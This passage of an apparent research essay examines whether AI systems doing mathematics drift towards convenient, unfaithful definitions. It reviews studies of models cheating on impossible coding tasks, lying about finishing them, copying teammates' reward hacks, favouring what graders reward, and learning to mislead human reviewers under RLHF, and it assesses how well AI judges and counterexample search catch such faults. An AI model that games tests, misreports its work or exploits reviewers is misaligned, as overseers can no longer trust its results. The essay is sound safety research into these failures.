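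A judge, which was a frozen copy of the original model, prevented this by scoring each statement for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved problem. The conjecturer's statements stayed about as short and simple as the originals over a long training run, which suggests that review can keep a system's statements sensible under sustained training. However, the team had first watched a long trial run, noted what was wrong with the statements and adjusted the judge's instructions to penalise those faults. Reviewers of a new definition would likewise need to know what faults to look for.

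*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes similar trouble in older systems. The developers of one had to filter out artificially complicated statements, and another produced longer statements instead of deeper ones.

A different reward led to a different fault in *CompassPlay* (2026), where the model that wrote statements copied a theorem it could see. The model got a higher reward if practising on its statements would change the solver in the same direction as practising on that theorem, which the solver had already proved. By the 75th round of training, 96% of the statements eligible for the reward were near copies of the theorem, and many differed only in their names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

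None of these systems drifted towards trivial theorems, because their developers gave little or no reward for them. An AI researcher rewarded for each accepted theorem would have no such safeguard unless its reviewers rejected trivial ones. The closest precedent is the translation model described earlier, which learned to repeat one irrelevant statement when it was rewarded only for valid syntax. The practice systems show that training changes which statements a model writes, but they can't show whether its definitions would become less faithful, because nobody had specified a concept for the statements to capture.

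### Cheating on impossible tasks

Bowkis and colleagues cite much higher rates of dishonesty in newer models than those seen on the logic problems. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that no program could complete. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

These tasks are similar in one way to the warehouse robot example, where nobody can prove the faithful claim that the robot is shutdown-safe. They also resemble the logic problems in which GPT-5 had to prove a wrong answer and usually gave up. We can't tell why the rates differ so much, because the models, tasks and instructions were all different, and the logic problems explicitly let the model answer that it had failed.

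The coding results apply only partly to definitions. They suggest that recent models sometimes cheat when a task can't be done honestly. But weakening a definition is less plainly wrong than cheating a test, because one can often give a respectable reason for it, such as the danger of a robot dropping its crate. Training against cheating might therefore have less effect on convenient definitions than on rigged tests. The cheating rates also come from impossible tasks, while many research problems are only hard.

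Other agents' behaviour can also affect whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem included one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could report the fault, but the instructions forbade them from using a trick to pass the test. Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

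Some agents cheated even without an example to copy. Among agents that could not see teammates' work, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions left this out. Cheating also spread when cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and only 2 after two warnings.

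An AI researcher that works from a library of accepted results is in a similar position. It would learn from a convenient definition in the library both how to get a theorem accepted and that reviewers allow such definitions. However, Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule on one kind of programming problem, and there is rarely an explicit rule about how strong a definition must be. The habit also faded when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. After a handover, the rate was 39%.

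Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Because it knew a cheat would work, this is better evidence of honesty than a low cheating rate from a model that couldn't find one. It suggests developers can train a capable model to report an impossible task, but it isn't evidence of how that model would define "safe".

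### Models that follow the grader

Cheating is one form of a more general habit of choosing what a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (a post on the same experiments as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning strengthens this habit. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. For each version, they trained two copies on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of Python code while users or developers prefer the opposite, and the other read the reverse.

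If f is the style in question, the measure is

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses f) − (how often the second copy uses f).

Suppose the first copy, which believes that graders like f, uses f in 80% of programs, and the second copy uses it in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the graders' favour. A model that followed its users' preferences would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both graders and users would have a gap near zero.

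The gap grew over o3's training, while the model's preference between other authorities changed much less. The late version's honesty also depended on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended strongly on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or that they reward finished tasks. The early version was much less affected by what it had read.

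The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) didn't find it when trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

An AI model of this kind would be worse at writing definitions than the small model of drift assumes. It could give faithful definitions to reviewers who check them and convenient ones to reviewers who check only the proof, so a test with careful reviewers would make it look better than it was. But Højmark and colleagues told their models what the grader wanted, whereas an AI system doing research would have to work out for itself that a reviewer tends to pass convenient definitions.

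A habit learned on some concepts might carry over to others. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because thinking about the reward is useful in every environment, while most tricks work in only a few. Defining the central term so that the proof is easy is also useful in almost every field, so an AI trained to do research in many subjects might learn it as a general method, although nobody has tested this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training setups. If researchers could label definitions as faithful or convenient, they could use this framework to measure which pressures make convenient definitions more common.

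### The missing experiment

Mathematicians have tested AI systems' proofs much more carefully than their definitions. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems and had 30 expert mathematicians grade the solutions. The researchers consider finding the right definitions at least as important as proving theorems. But they write that they have no "concrete proposals" for experiments that would measure whether an AI system can produce useful definitions, so they tested only proofs.

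Faithfulness is a narrower quality than usefulness and should be easier to test. Developers could train copies of one model on the same research problems, with the same computing power and the same rewards for accepted proofs and reviewer approval. Some copies would write their own definitions, while the others would use definitions that people had already fixed, as the AI agents did in the project that *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes.

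After training, both groups would have to define the same set of new concepts, because comparing the definitions used during training might show only that people write better definitions than AI systems do. Experts would then score each definition for faithfulness without knowing which group had produced it. First Proof's organisers similarly hid the source of each solution by naming the AI systems' solutions after animals, and at least two referees graded each one.

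If the copies that controlled their own definitions wrote less faithful ones, and the difference grew during training, that would be strong evidence of drift towards convenient definitions. If there were no difference, convenient definitions might have been too rare at the start, reviewers might have caught enough of them, or the habit might not have carried over to new concepts. The developers could distinguish these explanations by recording what kinds of definition each copy proposed during training, how often each kind led to a proof, and how often reviewers accepted it. They could also train a third group to write definitions for reviewer approval alone. If only the group that needed proofs drifted, the cause would be the reward for proofs rather than practice at writing definitions.

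A mix of problems that includes theorems the model can prove only occasionally would come closest to real research. Easy theorems create little pressure to change a definition, and false ones would test only how the copies respond to impossible tasks.

The experiment would be expensive but feasible. Suppose 20% of the definitions from one group were convenient and 40% from the other. By a standard calculation, experts would need to score about 80 definitions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The total of about 160 is roughly four times the 39 solutions that First Proof's referees graded. Definitions from the same training run would probably share faults, so the developers would also need several runs for each group.

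## Whether reviewers can tell a convenient definition from a faithful one

That experiment would need experts who can recognise a faithful definition, and training on reviewer approval needs reviewers who can recognise one many thousands of times. Reviewers are a safeguard only if they reject convenient definitions, because the system is rewarded for their approval. Most measurements of reviewers' accuracy come from translations of textbook mathematics, where they can compare the Lean statement with the original. They would probably do worse with a newly defined concept.

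### AI judges and textbook theorems

In *Beyond Compilation*, an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. It could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded these for faithfulness from 0 to 10, and a translation passed only if both judges gave it at least 9. Only 57.7% of the 227 passed.

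To calibrate this test, three human reviewers working blind scored 59 translations by the prover Aristotle. The test agreed with the majority of the reviewers on 54 of them. But most of the translations were faithful, so this agreement rate is little help in estimating how many unfaithful ones get through. The majority considered six of Aristotle's well-formed translations unfaithful, and the AI judges had passed two of those.

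The agent's own translations allow a better estimate of the false acceptance rate. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that the judges had rejected and agreed that 54 were unfaithful. An expert checked 70 that the judges had passed and found three mistakes. If the same proportion holds for all 131 that passed, the judges passed about six unfaithful translations and rejected 54, a false acceptance rate of roughly 9%. With so few mistakes in the sample, the true rate could be from about 4% to 22%. The limit in the earlier example of drift was 7.5%, so judges this accurate might or might not have prevented it.

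Human reviewers make mistakes too. According to one textbook statement, a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so a set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the translated conditions but not the conclusion. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and the AI judges gave it 6 and 10. On a set of 69 rejected translations, any two reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. Lean confirmed two errors that the majority had missed, including a missing assumption that made the statement false.

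A prover would have exposed the matrix mistake, so reviewers matter most for mistakes that leave the statement true and easy to prove. Several of the older systems in the study also made mistakes of this kind, including tautologies and conditions that nothing can meet. The AI judges rejected many of these translations, so they can recognise at least blatant convenient definitions.

In the same study, letting a system revise its work in response to Lean's error messages produced more translations that seemed faithful, but also more that were well-formed and failed the judges' test. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, of which the judges passed 45 and failed 9. With access to the error messages, it produced 203, of which they passed 127 and failed 76. When the agent could see error messages, 83% of the translations it finished in one or two steps passed, compared with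 12% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements probably take more steps anyway, so the revisions may not be the cause. Still, a reviewer has good reason to look more closely at a definition that an AI researcher has rewritten many times.

### When most rejections are mistakes

Newer models make fewer translation errors, so a rejection is weaker evidence of an error. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 well-formed translations by two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 and classified only four as real errors. Some of GPT-5.2's mistakes can be shown without relying on that review. It gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

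A short formula explains the pattern. Let e be the share of well-formed translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts, which is the false acceptance rate. The share of rejections that are correct is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Consider a judge that rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If the system being judged gets 30% of its translations wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. With the same error rates, only 8% of its rejections are correct for a system that gets 1% wrong.

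This is good news about translation, but it makes GPT-5.2's judgments less useful for training. According to the second review, GPT-5.2 often rejected faithful statements because they were formulated in an unusual way. A system trained on those rejections would learn to write in the style GPT-5.2 expects, which has little to do with faithfulness. People who found nearly every warning false might also stop reading the warnings. Nobody checked the newer models' translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so those models' overall error rate is unknown.

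### Finding one fault and missing the next

A judge can reach the right verdict on a definition without finding everything wrong with it. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* with 460 pairs of informal and Lean statements. Four experts in Lean and mathematics linked each phrase of the informal statement to the Lean code that expressed it, and marked each link as faithful or unfaithful. Eight AI models were then given the same task, along with the relevant definitions and assumptions.

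The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, was about 93% accurate at judging whether a statement as a whole was faithful. But it found every defect in only 34% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. In 68% of the statements with exactly two defects, it found one and missed the other. If it had found each defect independently of the other, this would have happened in 48%. Across the eight models, nearly two thirds of the defects were missed by a model in all three of its attempts.

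A judge needs to find only one defect to reject a definition, but the defects it misses matter when the author can revise and resubmit, as an AI researcher in training does constantly. Suppose the AI's definition of "shutdown-safe" assumes that nobody presses the button during a delivery, and also replaces "shuts down" with "eventually shuts down". The judge notices only the assumption and rejects the definition. The AI then removes the assumption and resubmits, leaving only the fault that the judge missed the first time. If the judge misses it again, the weakened definition is approved.

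Feng and colleagues also tested whether models notice when a question has no answer yet. A linear algebra textbook states a result about a space V, much later than it explains that V may use either real or complex numbers. Experts translated the result for complex numbers only in a well-known set of Lean problems, and other experts later judged that translation unfaithful. Someone who saw only the sentence about V could not know which numbers the author meant.

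The researchers removed the surrounding text from 146 statements, which left 85 that nobody could decide without it. Astra labelled only 28% of those 85 as undecidable and gave a definite verdict on the rest. When it received a version of the text that settled the meaning, it judged nearly all of the statements correctly. It had erred by filling in a missing assumption without detecting that it had done so.

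### What the ambiguity theorem rules out

The theorem that Bastounis and colleagues proved about ambiguity concerns a special case of this problem, in which a definition may not define anything. Imagine a textbook that contains a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one of them, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

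has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. A faithful translator has to find out whether n exists, and must refuse to translate the remark if it doesn't.

No algorithm can determine this for every polynomial on the list. A computer program can be encoded as a polynomial equation with nine or more unknowns, so that the equation for a given n has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. The number in the definition therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. This question is harder than the halting problem, because even a machine that could decide whether any given program halts on a given input could not always answer it. Bastounis and colleagues then add more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition,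 and each layer makes the problem harder, without limit.

Lean doesn't catch the mistake. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so the number in the definition doesn't exist. But the usual Lean command for "the smallest number such that" returns 0 when there is no such number. Lean then sets n = 0 and r = 1 and accepts the proof. An AI system that kept trying until Lean accepted a proof could easily arrive at this translation.

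The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is always right, but not one that sometimes answers "unknown". It also doesn't show how often hard cases occur in real textbooks. Reviewers can also avoid the problem by putting the burden of proof on the author. If a definition refers to "the smallest n", they can require a Lean proof that such an n exists and reject the definition without one. Requiring existence proofs would also catch some vacuous definitions of safety, because the author would have to prove that the model contains a reachable state in which someone presses the button.

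The more serious ambiguity in a word like "safe" is that people might know all the mathematical facts and still disagree about what it means. In the theorem, by contrast, everyone knows what the definition means, and the difficulty is establishing a mathematical fact, which may not be possible.

Bastounis and colleagues' examples from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations raise a separate question about whether the Lean code follows the written proof. In one step, the written proof limits the effect of pressure using a single measure of the fluid's motion. The Lean code uses a different argument to prove a different limit, which also involves a second measure. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch gives no reason to doubt the theorem, but it matters to readers who want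 to learn from the written proof or reuse its intermediate results.

They also describe a failure that does concern meaning. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified definitions and theorems. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems. One Lean user looked at a book in which Meta counted 56% of the chosen statements as translated, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another reported that in the algebraic geometry book, the system had proved only the results already in Lean's main library. These were forum comments, not a systematic audit, but they suggest that AI judges can approve a large body of work whose faults are obvious to an expert.

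### When approval becomes the reward

A judge's error rate can change once a system trains on the judge's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration, and it used small models. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trains on a reward that imitates human ratings. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

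Training made people approve of the work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the task and the reward, but the work became hardly any more correct. The false acceptance rate also rose on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading questions, it rose from 41% to 65% with a reward based on people's ratings of similar arguments. On the programs, it rose by 18 points. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

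The programming task shows how this can happen without any intention to deceive. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with only two or three simple tests. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. If reviewers tried out a definition of "shutdown-safe" only on an idle robot, an AI researcher would likewise learn to write definitions that pass easy tests and fail harder ones.

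These people had little time, and the reward approximated their judgment instead of using it directly. Experts with a week to study a definition would surely do better, but no developer can have experts spend that long on every definition produced in training. In practice, most of the reward would have to come from an AI judge, which is quicker.

Later work finds similar weaknesses in AI judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that language models judging mathematics without special training for the job are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that used certain technical terms, so the program had the model begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. This broke no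 rule and raised the scores, but the explanations were no better.

The same paper shows that calibration can be misleading. Its developers adjusted their judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set of cases, but it agreed on only 52% of the full set. A judge of definitions could have the same problem if developers calibrated it on ordinary textbook statements and then used it to reward a system that invents new concepts.

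Approval doesn't always fail in this way. In the self-play experiment described earlier, a judge kept a system's practice statements short and relevant over a long training run, after the researchers had told the judge which faults to penalise. Developers could also regularly give a sample of accepted definitions to reviewers whose verdicts don't affect the reward. If those reviewers rejected a growing share of what the training judge accepted, the judge would no longer be a reliable source of reward.

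### How a person checks a Lean statement

To check meaning, human reviewers start from the theorem and work down through its definitions. Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena sets out questions to ask about AI-written Lean code before believing that it proves a paper's theorem. He first asks what the main statement in the code is and whether it matches the one in the paper. This check is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but it can't be skipped. One of OpenAI's papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying code is a corollary from the same paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself. This is one of the roughly 38 cases mentioned earlier in which OpenAI's code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

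A reviewer should next check that the code compiles, which means that Lean accepts all of it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A reviewer should also search the code for added axioms and for "sorry", the word that makes Lean accept a gap in a proof. Computers can do nearly all of this work, but only a person or an AI judge can compare the meanings.

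That comparison gets longer when the statement uses concepts that nobody has defined in Lean before. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes a few lines to state in a textbook, but a proposed Lean version rests on more than 10,000 lines of new code because Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacks several of the concepts involved. The length is a particular problem because the conjecture has no proof yet, so readers have to judge the definitions by reading them. For the classification of finite simple groups, the existence of a proof was strong evidence that the definitions were right. If a prover later succeeded on the Hodge conjecture, readers would have to ask whether it had solved the problem or found a mistake in those 10,000 lines.

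In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but regards doing so as an appeal to authority. Friedman takes from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes the view that a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists each claim until the argument compels belief. Lean can replace the sceptic in checking the steps of a proof, but someone else has to ask whether a definition covers cases such as a robot carrying a crate.

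### Giving reviewers less to check

A library that people already trust helps reviewers most. A reviewer who traces a definition down to Mathlib can usually stop there, because experts have checked its contents and other mathematicians use them every day. According to Hales, more than 700 people have contributed to it. A library written by an AI system doesn't offer the same assurance until people have checked it. Even trusted definitions can mislead someone who doesn't know their conventions. Mathlib deliberately uses zero as the "inverse" of a matrix that has none and as the smallest number when there isn't one, and both conventions led to unfaithful statements when a translator ignored them.

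Reviewers can also check a statement more easily if it depends on few definitions. To check what the classification of finite simple groups states, a reviewer would need to read only the 5,600 lines that define its terms. Developers could reward AI researchers for keeping such definitions short, but they would need to do so carefully, because the shortest definition of safety is unlikely to be the most faithful one.

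People can write the most important definitions themselves. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements and an AI model writes the rest of the code. Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, could check with confidence after about ten hours of Lean classes that AI models had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly. This suggests that reading Lean is not the main obstacle. But Taylor already knew what the papers meant, while a person reviewing an AI researcher's new concept has to work out both what the code defines and what it should define.

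STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the paper. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or why it is studied. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must give the talk and be visible in the video. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

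Other rules limit the volume of work and make authors accountable for it. STOC allows each person to appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every listed author must be human. Authors and reviewers may both use AI models, but authors must disclose any substantial use. Even so, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, though outside reviewers read some of them.

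The committee describes the rules as experiments, and their effect on definitions is uncertain. An author who has to explain to reviewers why a robot that finishes its delivery before shutting down counts as "shutdown-safe" will at least have to think about the question. However, the instructions don't ask authors to defend their definitions, and reviewers don't have to watch the videos. A good talk is also evidence that the author understands the paper, not that the definition is faithful. If developers rewarded AI systems for their explanations, Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the explanations would become more persuasive whether or not the definitions improved.

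### Why disputed concepts are harder

A reviewer of translated mathematics compares one text with another. If the textbook has "real or complex" and the Lean code has "complex", the code is wrong, and the reviewer can show anyone the two passages. For "safe", the reviewer has to compare a text with an idea, and two reviewers may have different ideas. The AI models in Feng and colleagues' tests did well once somebody had stated the intended reading, but they rarely noticed when a reading was missing, and a disputed concept may have no agreed reading to state.

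Mathematicians can also settle many of their disagreements. When three reviewers gave the matrix statement 10, 5 and 2, a single example showed who was right. Suppose three reviewers gave the same scores to a definition under which a robot may take ten seconds to stop. One might be thinking of a person in front of the robot, and another of the crate it would drop if it stopped suddenly. No calculation would show that either had made a mistake. Comparing an AI judge with the majority of experts, the usual way to calibrate it, would then measure how well it predicts the more popular opinion.

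Reviewers' experience also helps less with a concept that an AI researcher defined last week, because nobody has had years to develop intuitions about it. Friedman describes explaining a problem to a famous mathematician, who saw within one conversation which assumptions it needed. Friedman and an adviser had taken months to reach the same conclusion. Friedman attributes the mathematician's speed to intuitions built up over many years of questioning and correcting them.

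If people disagree about what "safe" means and several definitions are respectable, a reviewer has no clear ground for rejecting any of them. A system trained on approval can then propose whichever makes its theorem easiest to prove. Each approval might be reasonable, yet the accepted definitions would consistently lean towards those that are easy to prove things about. Reviewers who looked at one paper at a time would struggle to notice this. They would have a better chance if the author had to say which meaning of "safe" the definition is meant to capture and which others it leaves out. A reviewer can compare "stops within ten seconds of any press" with the Lean code, even if people still disagree about whether ten seconds is safe.

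## Whether searching for counterexamples exposes a convenient definition

Reviewers can confirm a fault in a definition more easily than they can rule faults out, so developers could train a second AI system, an attacker, to look for faults. They would reward it for each case it finds where the definition and the concept disagree.

A computer can fully check some counterexamples, such as the warehouse robot carrying a crate with its button pressed, which refutes the original shutdown theorem. For a counterexample to a definition, the attacker has to show how the definition classifies a case, and someone has to judge whether that classification fits the concept. Lean can prove that the robot that fights people off meets the definition of shutdown-safe, but it can't prove that people would refuse to call that robot safe.

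### A gun that nobody fired

Conceptual counterexamples have been very useful in research on causation, where people want to define when one particular event caused another. Under the usual legal test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. This test fails if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, although Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

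Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles this case, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares both versions with a third. All of them describe a situation with variables and equations. Leaving out some details, the 2001 version counts X = x as a cause of an outcome if both occurred and we can set some other variables, W, to values such that

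- the outcome does not occur if we change X, and
- the outcome does occur if X keeps its real value, even if we also hold any of the variables outside W at their real values.

For the bottle, W is Billy's throw, and we suppose that Billy didn't throw. The bottle then breaks only if Suzy throws.

In 2003 Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample. A prisoner dies (D) if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires a separate gun:

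D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C.

In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and the prisoner dies. Let W consist of B and C, and set B = 1 and C = 0. The equation then reduces to D = A, so the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives if A doesn't, which satisfies both conditions. The 2001 definition therefore implies that A caused the death by loading B's gun, even though B never fired it.

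The 2005 version blocks this by requiring the second condition to hold even if we make only some of the changes to W. If we set C to 0 but leave B at its real value of 0, then D = (1 ∧ 0) ∨ 0 = 0. The prisoner lives although A loaded the gun, so A is not a cause. Halpern's 2015 version reaches the same result more simply. It lets us hold other variables only at their real values, and since C really did fire, the prisoner dies whatever A does.

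This counterexample was effective because hardly anyone would say that A killed the prisoner. Besides excluding this case, the 2015 version no longer needs the second condition, takes less computation to apply, and handles other cases that the 2005 version got wrong. In one of these, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. The 2005 version counts the antidote as a cause of the person's survival, because it would have mattered had there been poison. The 2015 version counts it only as part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint.

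Other cases are harder to settle. Suppose a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights when at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The 2005 version counts A's position as a cause of the light, which seems wrong because A matches nothing. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, defends the definition by arguing that each such example fits two different stories. The lamp might instead light whenever some position has no switch in it. This rule gives the same results, but A's position now seems to matter, since A left position 0 empty. Adding variables to the model can show which story is meant.

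A judge of counterexamples therefore has to assess the model as well as the definition. An author whose definition of safety is under attack could also reply that the attacker has modelled the robot wrongly. Sometimes this would be right, but someone might use the same reply to defend a model in which nobody can press the button.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the "right" one, and thinks one can at best show that it is useful. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's original account and doubts that examples alone will ever produce agreement, because there are "too many examples and even more intuitions". Beckers started from the general idea that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect, and derived twelve definitions from it, one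 of which is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version. To avoid relying on personal intuitions, Beckers tested the candidates mainly on Halpern and Pearl's own examples and verdicts, and a definition other than Halpern's did best. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), new proposals and counterexamples are still appearing, and some authors now argue for several definitions instead of one. Counterexamples have still eliminated bad candidates. Beckers considers it safe to say that everyone has rejected Pearl's first definition, from 2000.

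### Definitions that grow without improving

Language models do much worse when they look for counterexamples to definitions and repair them by themselves. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, May 2026) reports an experiment on 20 everyday concepts, ten nouns such as "friend" and "game" and ten verbs such as "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each. One instance of a language model then described a case that the definition would get wrong, another instance revised the definition, and the process repeated. The revision instructions ruled out changing the subject, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions.

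The longest chains ran for 50 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash picked at random for each step. There were six chains per concept, or 6,000 rounds in all. In a separate set of ten-round chains, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts. The models saw the full history in half the chains of each kind and only the current definition in the other half, but the results differed little.

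Some of the attacks succeeded and others failed. Against the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun", Opus 4.5 offered a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing, and all the judges agreed that poker is still a game. Against a definition of "neighbor" that required close proximity, the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. The judges replied that two miles can be close in the countryside, so the definition already covered the case.

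The judges were Opus 4.5 and five people: Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy. On a sample of 60 counterexamples from the Opus chains, the people accepted 32% on average and Opus accepted 60%. The human raters often disagreed with one another, and Opus agreed with their majority about as well as they agreed among themselves. But in 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and an individual rater, Opus had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. These counts imply that, on average, a human rater agreed with 47% of Opus's acceptances and 90% of its rejections.

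One dispute was about whether children's make-believe with no fixed rules is a game. Opus accepted that it is and that the definition wrongly excluded it, appealing to developmental psychologists and game theorists. Four of the five people said it wasn't a game, and the fifth said only that calling it one was plausible.

In the 50-round chains, the definitions became slightly more accurate over the first two rounds and then stopped improving. They kept getting longer, from 11 words to 95 on average, and often turned into lists of special cases despite the instructions. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Opus made all these ratings, so people would probably have accepted fewer of the counterexamples.

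The accuracy ratings didn't rise as the share of valid attacks fell, so the decline probably doesn't mean that the definitions improved and had fewer faults left to find. Most of the later repairs were probably responses to faults that didn't exist, since the instructions required a counterexample in every round, whether or not the definition still had a clear fault. Some definitions also switched back and forth. For example, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not only know facts, was added to or removed from the definition of "expert" about four times per ten-round chain.

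All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be better at both finding counterexamples and revising definitions. When Opus played alone, 36% of its counterexamples were already valid, compared with 21% for the mixed group, though its chains were also shorter. Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask people to play the same game, so we don't know whether 50 quick rounds would have improved a philosopher's definition. The three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition took 14 years, during which many people looked for counterexamples and had time to discard the bad ones. The contrast between that history and the models' results may therefore reflect the pace and the number of critics as much as the difference between people and models.

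### Counterexamples that a machine can check

If a text already fixes the meaning of a statement, a computer can do much more of the checking. *The Faithfulness Gap* tests a Lean translation against nearby statements called probes, some of which should follow from the original theorem and some of which should not. A prover then checks whether the same probes follow from the translation, and each mismatch is evidence of a fault.

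To find probes likely to reveal an error, the method deliberately damages the original statement, for example by swapping two quantifiers or deleting a condition. A language model then looks for a probe that separates the original from the damaged version. One test used the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, and a translation left out "closed". The probe was the function 1/x between 0 and 1, which refuted the translation because it is continuous there but not uniformly continuous.

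On a collection of statements with planted errors, the probes detected 89.6% of the unfaithful translations while wrongly flagging 3% of the faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, an AI judge detected 63.3%, and a test that flagged only unprovable statements detected 41.2%. The probes found over 90% of the errors in quantifiers and conditions, but only 66% of the errors where a term had the wrong type, such as a whole number in place of a real one. When a translation system received the method's results as feedback, the share of unfaithful translations fell from 19.4% to 10.3%.

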